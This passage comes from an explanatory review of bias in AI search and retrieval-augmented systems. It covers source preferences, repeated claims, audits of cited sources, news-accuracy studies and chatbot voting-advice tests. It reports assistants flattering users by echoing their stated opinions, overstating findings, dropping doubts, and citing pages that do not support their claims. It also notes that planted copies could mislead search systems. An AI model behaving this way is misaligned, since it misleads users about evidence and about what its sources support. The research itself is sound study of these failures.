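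The models were two small versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and ten open models from the Llama, Phi, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The larger ones, such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Phi-4, had strong source preferences and ranked outlets in similar orders. The smallest Llama and Qwen models had weak preferences. All twelve are small by current standards, so the test can't show what the largest models do, but nothing in it suggests that the preferences fade as models grow.

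The test is a little unfair to the models, because when two stories are identical, the outlet's name is the only evidence left about standards, and a person might use it too. Some of the preferences were also sensible. In a version with research papers, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96 per cent of comparisons when the papers were about health and in 19 per cent when they were about computer vision. Other preferences are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 per cent of the time under its ordinary name but only 53 per cent under its handle on X, although the organisation's standards are the same.

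Khan and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with 3,855 news events from AllSides. For each event, the model had to choose between three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets more when the outlets' names were shown than when they were hidden. When the researchers swapped the names, right-leaning articles did much better under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets than they had under their own.

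This complicates a common way of measuring political bias. A researcher who finds that a model tends to pick left-leaning articles might conclude that it favours left-leaning arguments, when it is largely responding to the outlets' reputations. Hiding the publishers' names from the generator would remove most of the effect of reputation but leave any preference for the arguments themselves. It would also remove information that helps distinguish careful newspapers from careless ones.

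Khan and colleagues take no position on whether source preferences are desirable. If the baseline is the weight of evidence, favouring outlets with a good record for accuracy is reasonable, but the experiment does not show that the models' rankings follow accuracy. It is also unclear where the rankings come from. They counted how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text, but the counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News appeared often and ranked low, while the BBC and CNN appeared less often and ranked high.

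Telling models not to favour any source had little effect, and for some models it increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. But when Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to concentrate on price when choosing an Amazon seller, it chose the cheapest offer 70 per cent of the time, up from 48.4 per cent without that instruction. It seems easier to make a model consider a factor than ignore one. A company that adds "be unbiased" to its generator's instructions should therefore check whether the answers have changed.

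### Repeated claims

Real outlets have political reputations, which makes it hard to separate a preference for newspapers in general from a preference for particular ones. To avoid this problem, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented sources. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth, and attributed each table to a made-up government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual. They then asked the model which value was right.

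They measure how much the probability of an answer changes when the sources appear. For example, a model choosing between two dates might give the first a probability of 50 per cent without sources, and 62 per cent when a newspaper supports it and a social media user supports the second. The preference for the newspaper is then 12 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes the effect of any tendency the model already had to favour that date.

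Overall, the models favoured government agencies first, then newspapers, and then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Preferring government records to an anonymous account is reasonable when the question is someone's date of birth, but less so when the government is a party to the dispute. Schuster and colleagues also note that institutions can be captured by outside interests.

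When the table from a social media user appeared twice and the government's table once, all 13 models switched to favouring the user's version. The second copy came from the same user and so added no evidence, but it moved the preference by about 30 points on average. Two copies from two different users moved it by about 34 points. When the researchers instead put both users' names on a single table, which added a second source without repeating the text, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still favoured the government's version. The models were responding mostly to the repeated text and very little to the number of people who vouched for it.

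This is one of the more worrying results for AI search because the web is full of copies. If three sites reprint a mistaken press release and one agency publishes a correction, a retriever may pass the generator three copies of the mistake and one of the correction. Someone could also make copies on purpose to mislead a search system. Removing exact duplicates would have solved the problem in the experiment, but articles on the web often repeat a claim in different words, sometimes because several reporters have confirmed it independently.

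Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect of repetition but did not reliably restore the original ranking. They got better results by further training Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and also telling it to consider credibility. The effect of repetition fell by up to 79.2 per cent, while the model kept at least 72.5 per cent of its original preference for credible sources.

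The 13 models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers took each answer directly from the model's probabilities, so the models could not reason before answering. A current system that does reason first might notice that two passages are copies, but this isn't a safe assumption, since the largest models tested were as susceptible to repetition as the rest.

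### Lost doubts and the user's framing

The same experiment is also relevant to false confidence. A careful reader who had only two conflicting tables might decline to answer. Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with "Can't be answered" as a third option, and nine of the 13 models gave that option a probability of less than 13 per cent when the tables had named sources. A system that behaved this way in prose would report one of the two conflicting figures without mentioning the conflict.

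Summaries can lose qualifications even when the sources agree. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the scientific texts they summarised. A typical error was to turn a result about the people in one study into a claim about people in general. Even when prompted for accuracy, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in a model's summary as in one written by a person. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear by itself.

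An AI search system answering a question about the minimum wage might turn "fast-food restaurants in two states hired fewer teenagers" into "raising the minimum wage reduces youth employment". The answer would claim more than the cited pages support, even though every page would be relevant.

A generator can also follow the user's opinion when no retriever is involved. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five chat assistants to comment on arguments and other texts. Comments on the same text were more favourable when the user had said they liked it and less favourable when the user had said they disliked it. Those assistants are now several generations old, and the experiment involved no search, but it does show that a model can give a one-sided answer to a one-sided question without drawing on biased documents.

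### How the biases combine

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mitigating Bias in RAG* why making each part of a system neutral can fail to make the whole system balanced. They connected embedders to six generators and scored each document or answer +1 if it was conservative, −1 if it was liberal, and 0 if it was both or neither. Bias is the average score over all questions. The test had 200 political questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose from. One asks how changing the minimum wage affects workers and businesses. The liberal answer is that an increase raises the living standards of low-income workers, and the conservative answer is that it leads to job losses and hinders small businesses.

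They describe the combined bias with a linear equation:

*R* = *s* · *E* + *L* + *ε*

*R* is the bias of the whole system's answers. *E* is the embedder's bias, measured on the top document it retrieves for each question, so *E* includes any slant in the collection. *L* is the generator's bias when it answers without a document. The sensitivity, *s*, is how much *R* changes when *E* changes by one unit. It is 0 if the slant of the documents has no effect on the answers and 1 if the slant passes through in full. *ε* (epsilon) covers everything else that changes when the generator receives a document, for example because the document is poor or irrelevant.

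Llama 3.1 405B, the largest generator in the study, had a bias of −0.81 on its own, and the embedder had a bias of −0.43. The combined system had a bias of −0.47. Surprisingly, adding liberal documents made a liberal model less liberal. The equation fits this result only if *ε* is large and positive. A likely reason is that a model relies less on its own leanings when it is given a document, whatever the document's slant.

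Kim and colleagues then retrained the embedder in many versions, each more inclined than the last to retrieve conservative documents. *R* rose roughly linearly with *E*. For Llama 405B, the line reached zero when the embedder's bias was +0.04. Raising *E* by 0.47, from −0.43 to +0.04, removed a bias of 0.47, which implies a sensitivity of about 1.

The necessary correction grows as the sensitivity falls. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *s* were 0.5. Then

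change needed in *E* = 0.47 / 0.5 = 0.94

new *E* = −0.43 + 0.94 = +0.51

In both cases the embedder has to lean conservative. If its bias were exactly zero, the term *s* · *E* would vanish and the system would keep the bias *L* + *ε*, which is −0.04 with a sensitivity of 1 and about −0.26 with a sensitivity of 0.5. Only conservative-leaning documents can offset a liberal generator's bias, and their overall lean must be stronger when the generator is less sensitive.

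The table gives the political results for all six generators, all with the original embedder. The last column is calculated from the others in the same way as for Llama 405B, so it is a rough estimate.

| Generator | Bias alone (*L*) | Bias with documents (*R*) | Embedder bias that brings *R* to zero | Implied sensitivity (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | +0.40 | 0.60 |
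| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | +0.11 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | +0.04 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | +0.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | +0.53 | 0.54 |

Gemma 9B shows the opposite danger from Llama. It was close to neutral on its own, but the liberal documents made it more liberal and nearly doubled its bias. A company that tested only the generator would have approved it and shipped the more biased system.

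The sensitivities also allow a rough estimate of how much a slanted query affects the answer through the retriever. The largest average gap that Tang and colleagues found in matched queries was 0.045, on a similar scale. Even if the generator had a sensitivity of 1, the answers to the left-wing and right-wing queries would differ by only about 0.045. If two users with opposite views get very different answers from a real product, the cause is more likely to be the rewriting of the query or the generator's tendency to agree with the user.

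Reverse-biasing the embedder takes little compute. The embedder that Kim and colleagues retrained has 109 million parameters, about 1/3,700 as many as Llama 405B, and training each version took less than two hours on a graphics processor. The version that balanced Llama 405B found relevant documents almost as well as the original, scoring 0.513 on a standard test against the original's 0.526. It also kept the system balanced when the researchers slightly changed the mix of liberal and conservative documents in the collection.

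However, the correction fits only one generator. The embedder that balances Mistral 7B has a bias of +0.53. If a company connected it to Llama 405B and the linear relationship held, the system would have a bias of about +0.49, making it as conservative as the original was liberal. Companies often replace their generators, and they would need to measure the bias again each time. The measurement is also uncertain, because it depends on a language model to label documents as liberal or conservative. In a check on political documents, that model agreed with human judges 60 per cent of the time, and the judges agreed with one another only 64 per cent of the time.

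A system can also average zero on this scale across 200 questions and still give a one-sided answer to every one of them. A reverse-biased embedder balances the answers by retrieving slanted documents. If the product cites its sources, an auditor who counted the citations would find a conservative bias that the answers don't have.

*Fair RAG* (2026) describes a different approach, which corrects both retrieval and generation. It reorders the retrieved documents towards a chosen mix of groups, measures the remaining skew, and slightly adjusts the generator's output to compensate. The approach reduced disparities when the system classified people's occupations, but that task is very different from writing an answer about wages, and someone still has to choose the mix of groups.

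Kim and colleagues tested generators from 2024, so their exact figures won't carry over to current products. The differences within the Llama family may hold for longer. Larger models were more sensitive to the documents, which Kim and colleagues attributed to their being better at following instructions, including the instruction to use the document. If that is right, the choice of documents influences a large current model's answers more than it influenced those of most models in these experiments.

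## Audits of the sources that AI search cites and how it summarises them

Laboratory experiments can show where bias might enter an AI search system, but not how much reaches users of a real product. Researchers measure that through audits, in which they send many queries to a deployed system and analyse the responses. Because most auditors see only the finished answer and its citations, they often can't tell what caused a slant, even when they can describe it precisely.

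### How researchers build an audit

An auditor first chooses a set of queries, and this choice affects nearly every result. Grossman, Liu and colleagues, in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025. For each query, they recorded the ordinary results, any AI Overview, and an answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter models. Google showed an overview for 94.6 per cent of complex questions from a Reddit forum but only 17.4 per cent of product keywords from Amazon, so an audit of either set alone would give a poor idea of the product.

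Next come the location, the device and the number of repetitions. Grossman and colleagues simulated a phone in Newark, New Jersey, and then repeated 100 of the queries under other conditions. To compare two lists of sources, they used Jaccard similarity:

*J* = sources on both lists / distinct sources on either list

Two lists of ten pages with three pages in common contain 17 distinct pages, so *J* is 3/17, or about 0.18. When Grossman and colleagues sent the same query twice at the same time, *J* averaged 0.78 for ordinary Google results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Changing the location from Newark to Austin, Texas, made little difference, but switching between phone and desktop lowered *J* for AI Overviews to 0.55. Trivial edits to the query, such as "what's" for "what is", also changed an overview's sources more than repeating the query did. An auditor needs these figures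 because a difference between two systems means little unless it is larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same system.

The auditor then sorts the sources by type, popularity or credibility, often using a language model or a commercial rating service, and compares them with a baseline, which in most audits of citations is an ordinary Google search.

### How far the sources differ

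*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 11,000 queries that people had typed into Google around 2018, 1,000 on each of 11 topics such as history, religion and sport. (This is a different team from the Huang and colleagues who tested 13 retrievers.) The study compared ordinary Google results, AI Overviews, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without web search, and Perplexity's search tool connected to a Grok model from xAI. GPT-4o-mini is small and old, and neither it nor the Perplexity combination is quite what a visitor to ChatGPT or Perplexity would get.

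AI Overviews and ordinary Google shared about 81 of the 100 domains that each cited most, a similarity of 0.68. GPT-4o-mini with search shared only about 40 with ordinary Google, and the Perplexity system shared 55.

Chen, Wang and colleagues at the University of Toronto found much less overlap in *Navigating the Shift* (2026). They sent four AI systems 1,000 requests for consumer rankings, such as the best laptops or airlines, and compared the cited domains with those in Google's top ten results. For more than half of the queries, GPT-4o cited no domain that Google listed.

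| Audit | Systems compared | What counts as a match | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | Google with itself, run twice | Same page for the same query | 0.78 |
| Huang and colleagues | AI Overviews and Google | Same domain in the top 100 over all queries | 0.68 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with search and Google | Same domain in the top 100 over all queries | 0.25 |
| Grossman and colleagues | AI Overviews and Google | Same page for the same query | 0.18 |
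| Chen and colleagues | Perplexity Sonar Pro and Google | Same domain for the same query | 0.15 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o and Google | Same domain for the same query | 0.04 |

The figures of 0.68 and 0.18 both compare AI Overviews with ordinary Google. Most of the gap between them probably comes from whether matching domains or matching pages are counted. If an overview cites one Wikipedia article and Google lists another, the domains match but the pages don't. The subject of the query also matters. Many sites review laptops, for example, so two systems can easily cite different ones. Short lists also limit the overlap on a single query. GPT-4o-mini cited about three sources per query and Google listed about ten, so even if all three had come from Google's list, *J* would have been only 0.3.

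In the largest of these audits, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries, mostly on topics trending in the United States in summer 2025, to six AI products and to Google and Bing. Of the domains they collected, 37 per cent appeared only in AI answers and 38 per cent appeared in both kinds of search. But these figures pool six AI products against two traditional engines. Copilot supplied nearly half of the AI citations, so the 37 per cent may reflect Copilot's citations more than ChatGPT's.

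Low overlap with Google's first page is weak evidence that AI search is biased, because ordinary search engines also differ from one another. Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Bing on 100 queries, using a measure of overlap that gives more weight to top results. Google and Bing scored 0.14, while Google and AI Overviews scored 0.23 on the full set of queries. If departing from Google's results were bias, Bing's ordinary results would be more biased than Google's AI answers. Low overlap does show that people who switch to AI search will see different publishers.

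### Established sites or obscure ones

The audits seem to conflict on whether AI search favours well-known sites. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini took 27.3 per cent of its citations from encyclopaedias and other reference sites, against about 10 per cent for both kinds of Google search. News also made up a larger share of its citations. But Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI search generally cites less popular domains, and Grossman and colleagues found the same for Google's AI products.

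Part of the disagreement comes from differences between products. Zhang and colleagues used a public ranking of websites by popularity. The median site that ChatGPT cited ranked 713th, slightly more popular than Google Search's at 746th. The median was 1,362nd for Perplexity, 1,809th for Google's AI Mode, 2,507th for Grok, 3,805th for Gemini and 3,912th for Copilot. Bing's median was 2,412th, so three of the six AI products cited more popular sites than Bing did, and Grok's were only slightly less popular. The claim that AI search cites more obscure sites is therefore true mainly in comparison with Google.

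In the audit by Grossman and colleagues, the 1,000 most popular sites supplied similar shares of all ordinary Google results (37.8 per cent) and of all sources in AI Overviews (36.5 per cent). But they supplied 52.7 per cent of the top ordinary results and only 40 per cent of the first sources in overviews. Google displays only three of an overview's sources automatically, so the difference at the top probably affects users more than the overall difference.

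The rest of the disagreement comes from treating "popular" and "established" as the same thing. Reddit and Facebook are among the most visited sites in the world, so a system that replaces a Reddit thread with a Britannica article is citing a less popular but more established site. One of the more consistent findings in these audits is that AI search cites forums less than ordinary search does. Grossman and colleagues found that the share of queries for which Reddit appeared was 28 percentage points lower in AI Overviews than in ordinary results. In Chen and colleagues' study of 300 queries about consumer electronics, social and community sites made up 34 per cent of Google's sources but only 8 per cent of GPT-4o's and 1 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. But Grossman and colleagues also found that AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational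 institutions.

Whether citing fewer forums is an improvement depends on the question. Someone checking a drug dose is better off without Reddit, but it may be the best source for someone who wants to know what it is like to live with a particular illness.

Credibility ratings, like popularity, are a flawed baseline. Zhang and colleagues used scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates publishers, and converted them to a scale from −10 to +10. Gemini scored lowest, but 41 per cent of its rated citations were to Wikipedia, which scored −0.9. Bing scored highest, partly because 28 per cent of its rated domains were bing.com itself, which scored +6.3. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether Wikipedia's mediocre score is fair.

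### Google's own sites, sellers and machine-written pages

The share of queries for which YouTube appeared was 17 percentage points higher in AI Overviews than in ordinary Google results, and the share for google.com was nearly 3 points higher. Grossman and colleagues found a smaller increase for YouTube in Gemini. This fits the suspicion that Google favours its own properties but doesn't prove it. The serious charge would be what Phillips-Brown calls overriding, which means citing a YouTube video in place of a more relevant page. Nobody in this audit rated relevance, and a video may be the best answer to a question about cleaning a pizza stone. Investigators can use the finding to identify which answers they should examine.

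AI search also cites businesses heavily on some topics. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, companies' own sites supplied 52 to 68 per cent of the AI systems' citations for queries from people ready to buy electronics. That is reasonable when someone wants a shop, but heavy reliance on businesses is harder to defend for questions about renewable energy. For *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, Li and Sinnamon (2024) put such questions to Bing Chat and Perplexity in June 2023, with queries such as "why alternative energy is bad". At least 40 per cent of each system's citations on the topic went to businesses. Both products have changed a great deal since then.

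Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, examined how often AI search tools cite AI-written pages. They typed 712 questions about politics, health and the environment into the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, because answers obtained through a programming interface can differ. They could read the text of 19,154 cited pages, and the detector Pangram classed about 16 per cent of them as AI-written. The rate was 27.8 per cent for Copilot, 14.7 for Gemini, 9.4 for Perplexity and 7.3 for ChatGPT.

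The true share is probably higher. Pangram made no false accusations on 200 human texts, but it missed 31.4 per cent of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, the real figure would be

16 / (1 − 0.314) ≈ 23 per cent

This is only a rough correction, since nobody confirmed that a machine wrote all 105 articles. The result also does not show that AI search favours machine-written text, as some retrievers do in the laboratory, because Allaham and Diakopoulos audited only AI search and ordinary search engines may return just as much machine-written text. An AI-written page can be accurate, too. The finding matters mainly because a user who sees five citations may assume that five people looked into the question.

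### From the cited page to the answer

Huang and colleagues measured how much an answer uses each page it cites. They split the answers to 1,100 queries per system into single factual statements and used a language model to estimate how likely each cited page was to support each statement. A page's score is its average support for the statements minus the average across all the pages the answer cites. For example, if three cited pages have average support of 60, 50 and 10 per cent, the overall average is 40, so they score +20, +10 and −30 points. If a system drew evenly on its sources, every page would score near zero.

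In AI Overviews, pages from forums and social media averaged −22 points and Wikipedia +5. Wikipedia scored +3 with GPT-4o-mini and nearly +10 with the Perplexity system. Huang and colleagues conclude that citations can make an answer look more varied than its text is. For example, an overview may cite a Reddit thread alongside Wikipedia but contain almost nothing from the thread.

The text of AI overviews agrees with Wikipedia more than with the other pages cited beside it, although Grossman and colleagues found that overviews cite Wikipedia less often than ordinary search results do, by 12 percentage points. Both findings can be true because one is about agreement and the other is about how often Wikipedia is cited.

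The size of these effects is uncertain. A page can support a statement without being where the system got it. The method also uses the best-matching passage on each page, which favours long pages because they have more passages. When Huang and colleagues averaged over all passages instead, the apparent penalty for short pages in AI Overviews shrank from about 22 points to 1. Some of Wikipedia's advantage may have the same cause, as its articles tend to be long. Equal use of sources is also just a convenient baseline, since an answer that draws equally on a medical encyclopaedia and a forum post isn't obviously fairer than one that doesn't.

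The finding about hedging has attracted attention because it suggests false confidence. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up about 25 of every 1,000 words when GPT-4o-mini answered without searching, 15 when it searched (40 per cent fewer) and 10 in AI Overviews (60 per cent fewer). Words expressing certainty also became rarer, but by less. In Perplexity, hedging was only about 13 per cent lower, so the effect varies a lot between products.

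But this result doesn't show that AI search removes doubts that its sources expressed, because the comparison is with a model answering from memory, not with the cited pages. A model that has just looked up the population of a town has less reason to write "perhaps". AI Overviews also come from another company's model, which writes more tersely. Peters and Chin-Yee's experiments are better evidence that doubts are removed, because they compared each summary of a scientific text with its original and found that models overgeneralised.

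Grossman and colleagues measured confidence more directly by checking how answers began. On 1,000 debate questions, a third of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, including one on whether to restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. Gemini did so in 5.6 per cent of its answers, so two Google products can behave quite differently. Li and Sinnamon found that about 81 per cent of answers from Bing Chat and Perplexity supported the view stated or implied in the query. Some of this agreement is harmless, since many of the queries implied something true.

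The sources an AI answer cites may not determine what it recommends. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o search extracts about well-known products, swapped two of the product names throughout, and asked for a new ranking. Products moved by an average of 2.6 places. Shuffling the order of the extracts alone moved them by 2.3, so the swap added little. The model seems to have ranked famous brands largely from what it learned in training. If so, an audit of its citations would miss the main influence on the answer.

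### The study of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which means adding a judgment that the source didn't make.

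They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, and included missing links and claims that the cited page didn't support. Accuracy problems affected 20 per cent of answers, and lack of context affected 14 per cent. Gemini raised the overall figures considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average for sourcing problems would be about 18 per cent. All four assistants had accuracy problems in between 18 and 22 per cent of their answers.

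Some of the most striking examples involve opinion presented as fact. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news. Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet taken place. It cited several pages, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained the claim. Such cases seem to have become rarer in the BBC's tests, where the share of answers with problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12 per cent in December 2024 to 3 per cent six months later. The share with any significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent. The two rounds used different questions and different versions of the products, so the trend is only approximate.

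The broadcasters told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and the instruction probably caused some of the sourcing errors. The judges also worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Their ratings may still be right, and many of the errors are beyond dispute, but ratings by people with no stake in the result would be more persuasive on matters of judgment such as context.

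Most of what the study measured is error, which is bias only if it leans consistently in one direction. One kind of error did lean that way: assistants repeatedly gave outdated information. Three named Francis as pope after his death, including Copilot, whose answer also gave the date he died. Old web pages can't fully explain this, because Copilot's answer contained the current information and the generator still failed to use it properly. Chen and colleagues also found that AI systems cited newer pages than Google on consumer electronics, with a median age of 62 to 90 days compared with 130 for Google, although the researchers could date only about 60 per cent of Google's pages.

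Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures. All four assistants have had newer models since then, so the error rates are best read as describing the earlier models.

### Languages and countries

The same study has some of the broadest evidence on languages other than English. It covered 14 languages, including Georgian, Ukrainian and Lithuanian, and found serious errors in all of them. English speakers seem to have been better served. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 47 per cent of the answers the BBC assessed, against 72 per cent across all the broadcasters. The answers the BBC assessed also almost never lacked links, while missing links remained a problem elsewhere. However, the BBC's figures include extra questions of its own, and its journalists may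 have been more lenient, so language is only one possible explanation.

None of the 18 countries is in Africa, Latin America, or South or East Asia, and the large audits offer almost no evidence about those regions. Huang and colleagues searched from Illinois, and Grossman and colleagues from New Jersey and a few other places. Zhang and colleagues used American trends. Allaham and Diakopoulos removed questions that weren't relevant to the United States because they lacked the expertise to judge sources from elsewhere. That was sensible for one study, but when most researchers do the same, a large bias against Kenyan or Indonesian publishers could go unnoticed.

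Li and Sinnamon searched from Canada, in English, and found that 65 per cent of the citations went to American sources. The low number of Canadian sources surprised them. But they had no ordinary search results for comparison, and the United States publishes far more in English than Canada does, so the 65 per cent might only reflect the number of pages available. Even so, it is probably too much for a Canadian who needs to know about vaccination rules.

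### What an audit cannot see

Audit results go out of date quickly. By late 2026, newer models had replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, several of which were the cheaper or faster models even when researchers tested them. The newer models may cite better or worse sources. An audit's methods and queries stay useful for longer than its percentages, and Grossman and colleagues published theirs so that others could repeat the audit.

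Auditors also tend to simulate an unusual user, one who has no history or saved memories and asks a single question. Grossman and colleagues made 100 searches from a signed-in browser, and the sources they got were about as similar to those in their automated results as the sources from two automated runs were to each other. This is reassuring for Google, but it is little evidence of what a ChatGPT user with two years of saved conversations would see.

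The hardest limitation to overcome is that outsiders can see which pages an AI search system cites but not how it chose them. If an AI Overview leaves out a university's page, the index may have lacked it, the retriever may have ranked it low, or the generator may have received it but cited another page. Each cause needs a different fix. Website owners' choices complicate the diagnosis, since sites that block Google's AI crawler also appear less often in overviews. An auditor with access to the company's logs could tell these causes apart by checking which pages the system retrieved and which it passed to the generator.

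## Tests of AI search on elections and political questions

A political slant in AI search would probably matter most before an election. Elections also give researchers unusually good baselines, because polls, past results and party programmes are public. The simplest case is a voter who asks a chatbot which party to choose. Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the University of Amsterdam (2025) described a survey in which 17.2 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9 per cent of those aged 55 and over.

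### The Dutch voting-advice test

About a week before that election, the Dutch Data Protection Authority warned voters against such advice and published a test to explain why. The test, described in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), compared four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat) with two established online voting guides, StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

The authority used the guides' political statements to build simulated voter profiles whose answers matched the positions of particular parties. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports 200 profiles for each party in parliament. Each chatbot received a profile and had to name the three most suitable parties. The authority then checked whether the advice matched the party behind the profile.

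Chatbots put one of two parties first in over 56 per cent of cases. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports 30 per cent for the far-right PVV and 25 per cent for GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and Labour. One chatbot put one of these two parties first in over 80 per cent of cases.

Every party had the same number of profiles, so without bias each should have come first equally often. If the test included all fifteen parties that had won seats at the previous election, the two parties should have come first in 2/15 of cases, or about 13 per cent, which makes the bias towards them about 43 percentage points. The Christian Democrats (CDA), the farmers' party BBB, the Calvinist SGP and DENK hardly ever came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

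The chatbots recommended GroenLinks-PvdA to most progressive profiles and the PVV to most conservative ones, and almost never recommended a centrist party. The authority calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect in its later *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026).

The two parties were also the ones forecast to win the most seats. That would be a reasonable excuse for the chatbots if the users had said nothing about themselves. But these simulated voters had just listed their opinions, and someone who does that wants to know which party agrees with her.

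The authority blames the way chatbots work. Their developers did not build them as voting aids, and their advice relies on training data that outsiders cannot check and on web pages that may be wrong or out of date. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a language model predicts likely words. If a voter's views are towards one end of the spectrum, the model picks a party there that seems a safe choice, and it may fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues. According to International IDEA, the authority did not think the bias was deliberate.

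This is plausible, but the test could not confirm it. The authority says nobody can find out why a chatbot gives a voter particular advice, because the systems are not transparent. The explanation also fits badly with how often the chatbots recommended JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with comparatively little media coverage. They recommended it surprisingly often, but if they had defaulted to the best-known party on each side, JA21 should have done as badly as the CDA.

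Counting first places may also make a small difference in scores look large. If a model scored GroenLinks-PvdA at 75 and the liberal party D66 at 74 for every progressive profile, GroenLinks-PvdA would get all the first places with a lead of only one point. The voter would still get the wrong advice, but a developer would have less to correct than one would expect from the 56 per cent.

### What the voting guides assume

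The test treats the guides' way of matching voters to parties as correct, so it matters how they do it. StemWijzer and Kieskompas each ask about 30 questions and compare the answers with the parties' positions. In its simplest form, the calculation is

match = statements on which voter and party agree / statements answered

A voter who agrees with one party on 21 of 30 statements and with another on 20 gets matches of 70 and 67 per cent. If she switches from the first party's position to the second's on one statement, the order reverses. The ranking of similar parties therefore depends partly on which 30 statements the editors chose.

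Such a guide also assumes that parties will do what their programmes promise and that voters care mainly about agreement on issues. A voter may care more about whether she trusts the leader or whether the party could govern. The authority says that the guides do not give voting advice and only show which parties fit a user's preferences, but that difference is small to someone looking at a list with one party at the top. A better argument for the guides is that anyone can inspect and object to the statements, the parties' positions and the method.

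These assumptions weaken the test only a little. The profiles came from the guides' own statements, so the chatbots had to reproduce a calculation someone else had designed. A chatbot that preferred D66 to GroenLinks-PvdA for a borderline profile might not be wrong. But failing to mention the CDA to a voter who shares all of its positions is bad advice by almost any standard.

### Later tests in Hungary, the Netherlands and Germany

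The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaign group, ran a similar test before the Hungarian election of April 2026 and reported it in *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026). Researchers gave two voter profiles to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Each profile copied the exact positions of either the governing party, Fidesz, or its main challenger, Tisza, as listed in Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting guide. The researchers asked each system ten times whom a voter with each profile should support. The table shows how often the system identified the right party as the closest or most relevant.

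| System | Fidesz profile | Tisza profile |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The gap between Gemini's ten out of ten and one out of ten is far too large to be chance, even with so few answers. ChatGPT mentioned Tisza in two of its ten answers to the Tisza profile. Five of the ten named the Democratic Coalition, a small party that was unlikely to enter parliament, as a closest match, and all ten discussed parties that were not standing.

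Liberties does not establish a cause, but outdated information is a likely one. Tisza became a serious contender only in 2024, so a model's training data would contain far more about its older rivals, including those that had since dropped out. The error would resemble that of the assistants that kept naming Francis as pope. If this is right, the bias is against new parties in general, though in Hungary in 2026 it favoured the government.

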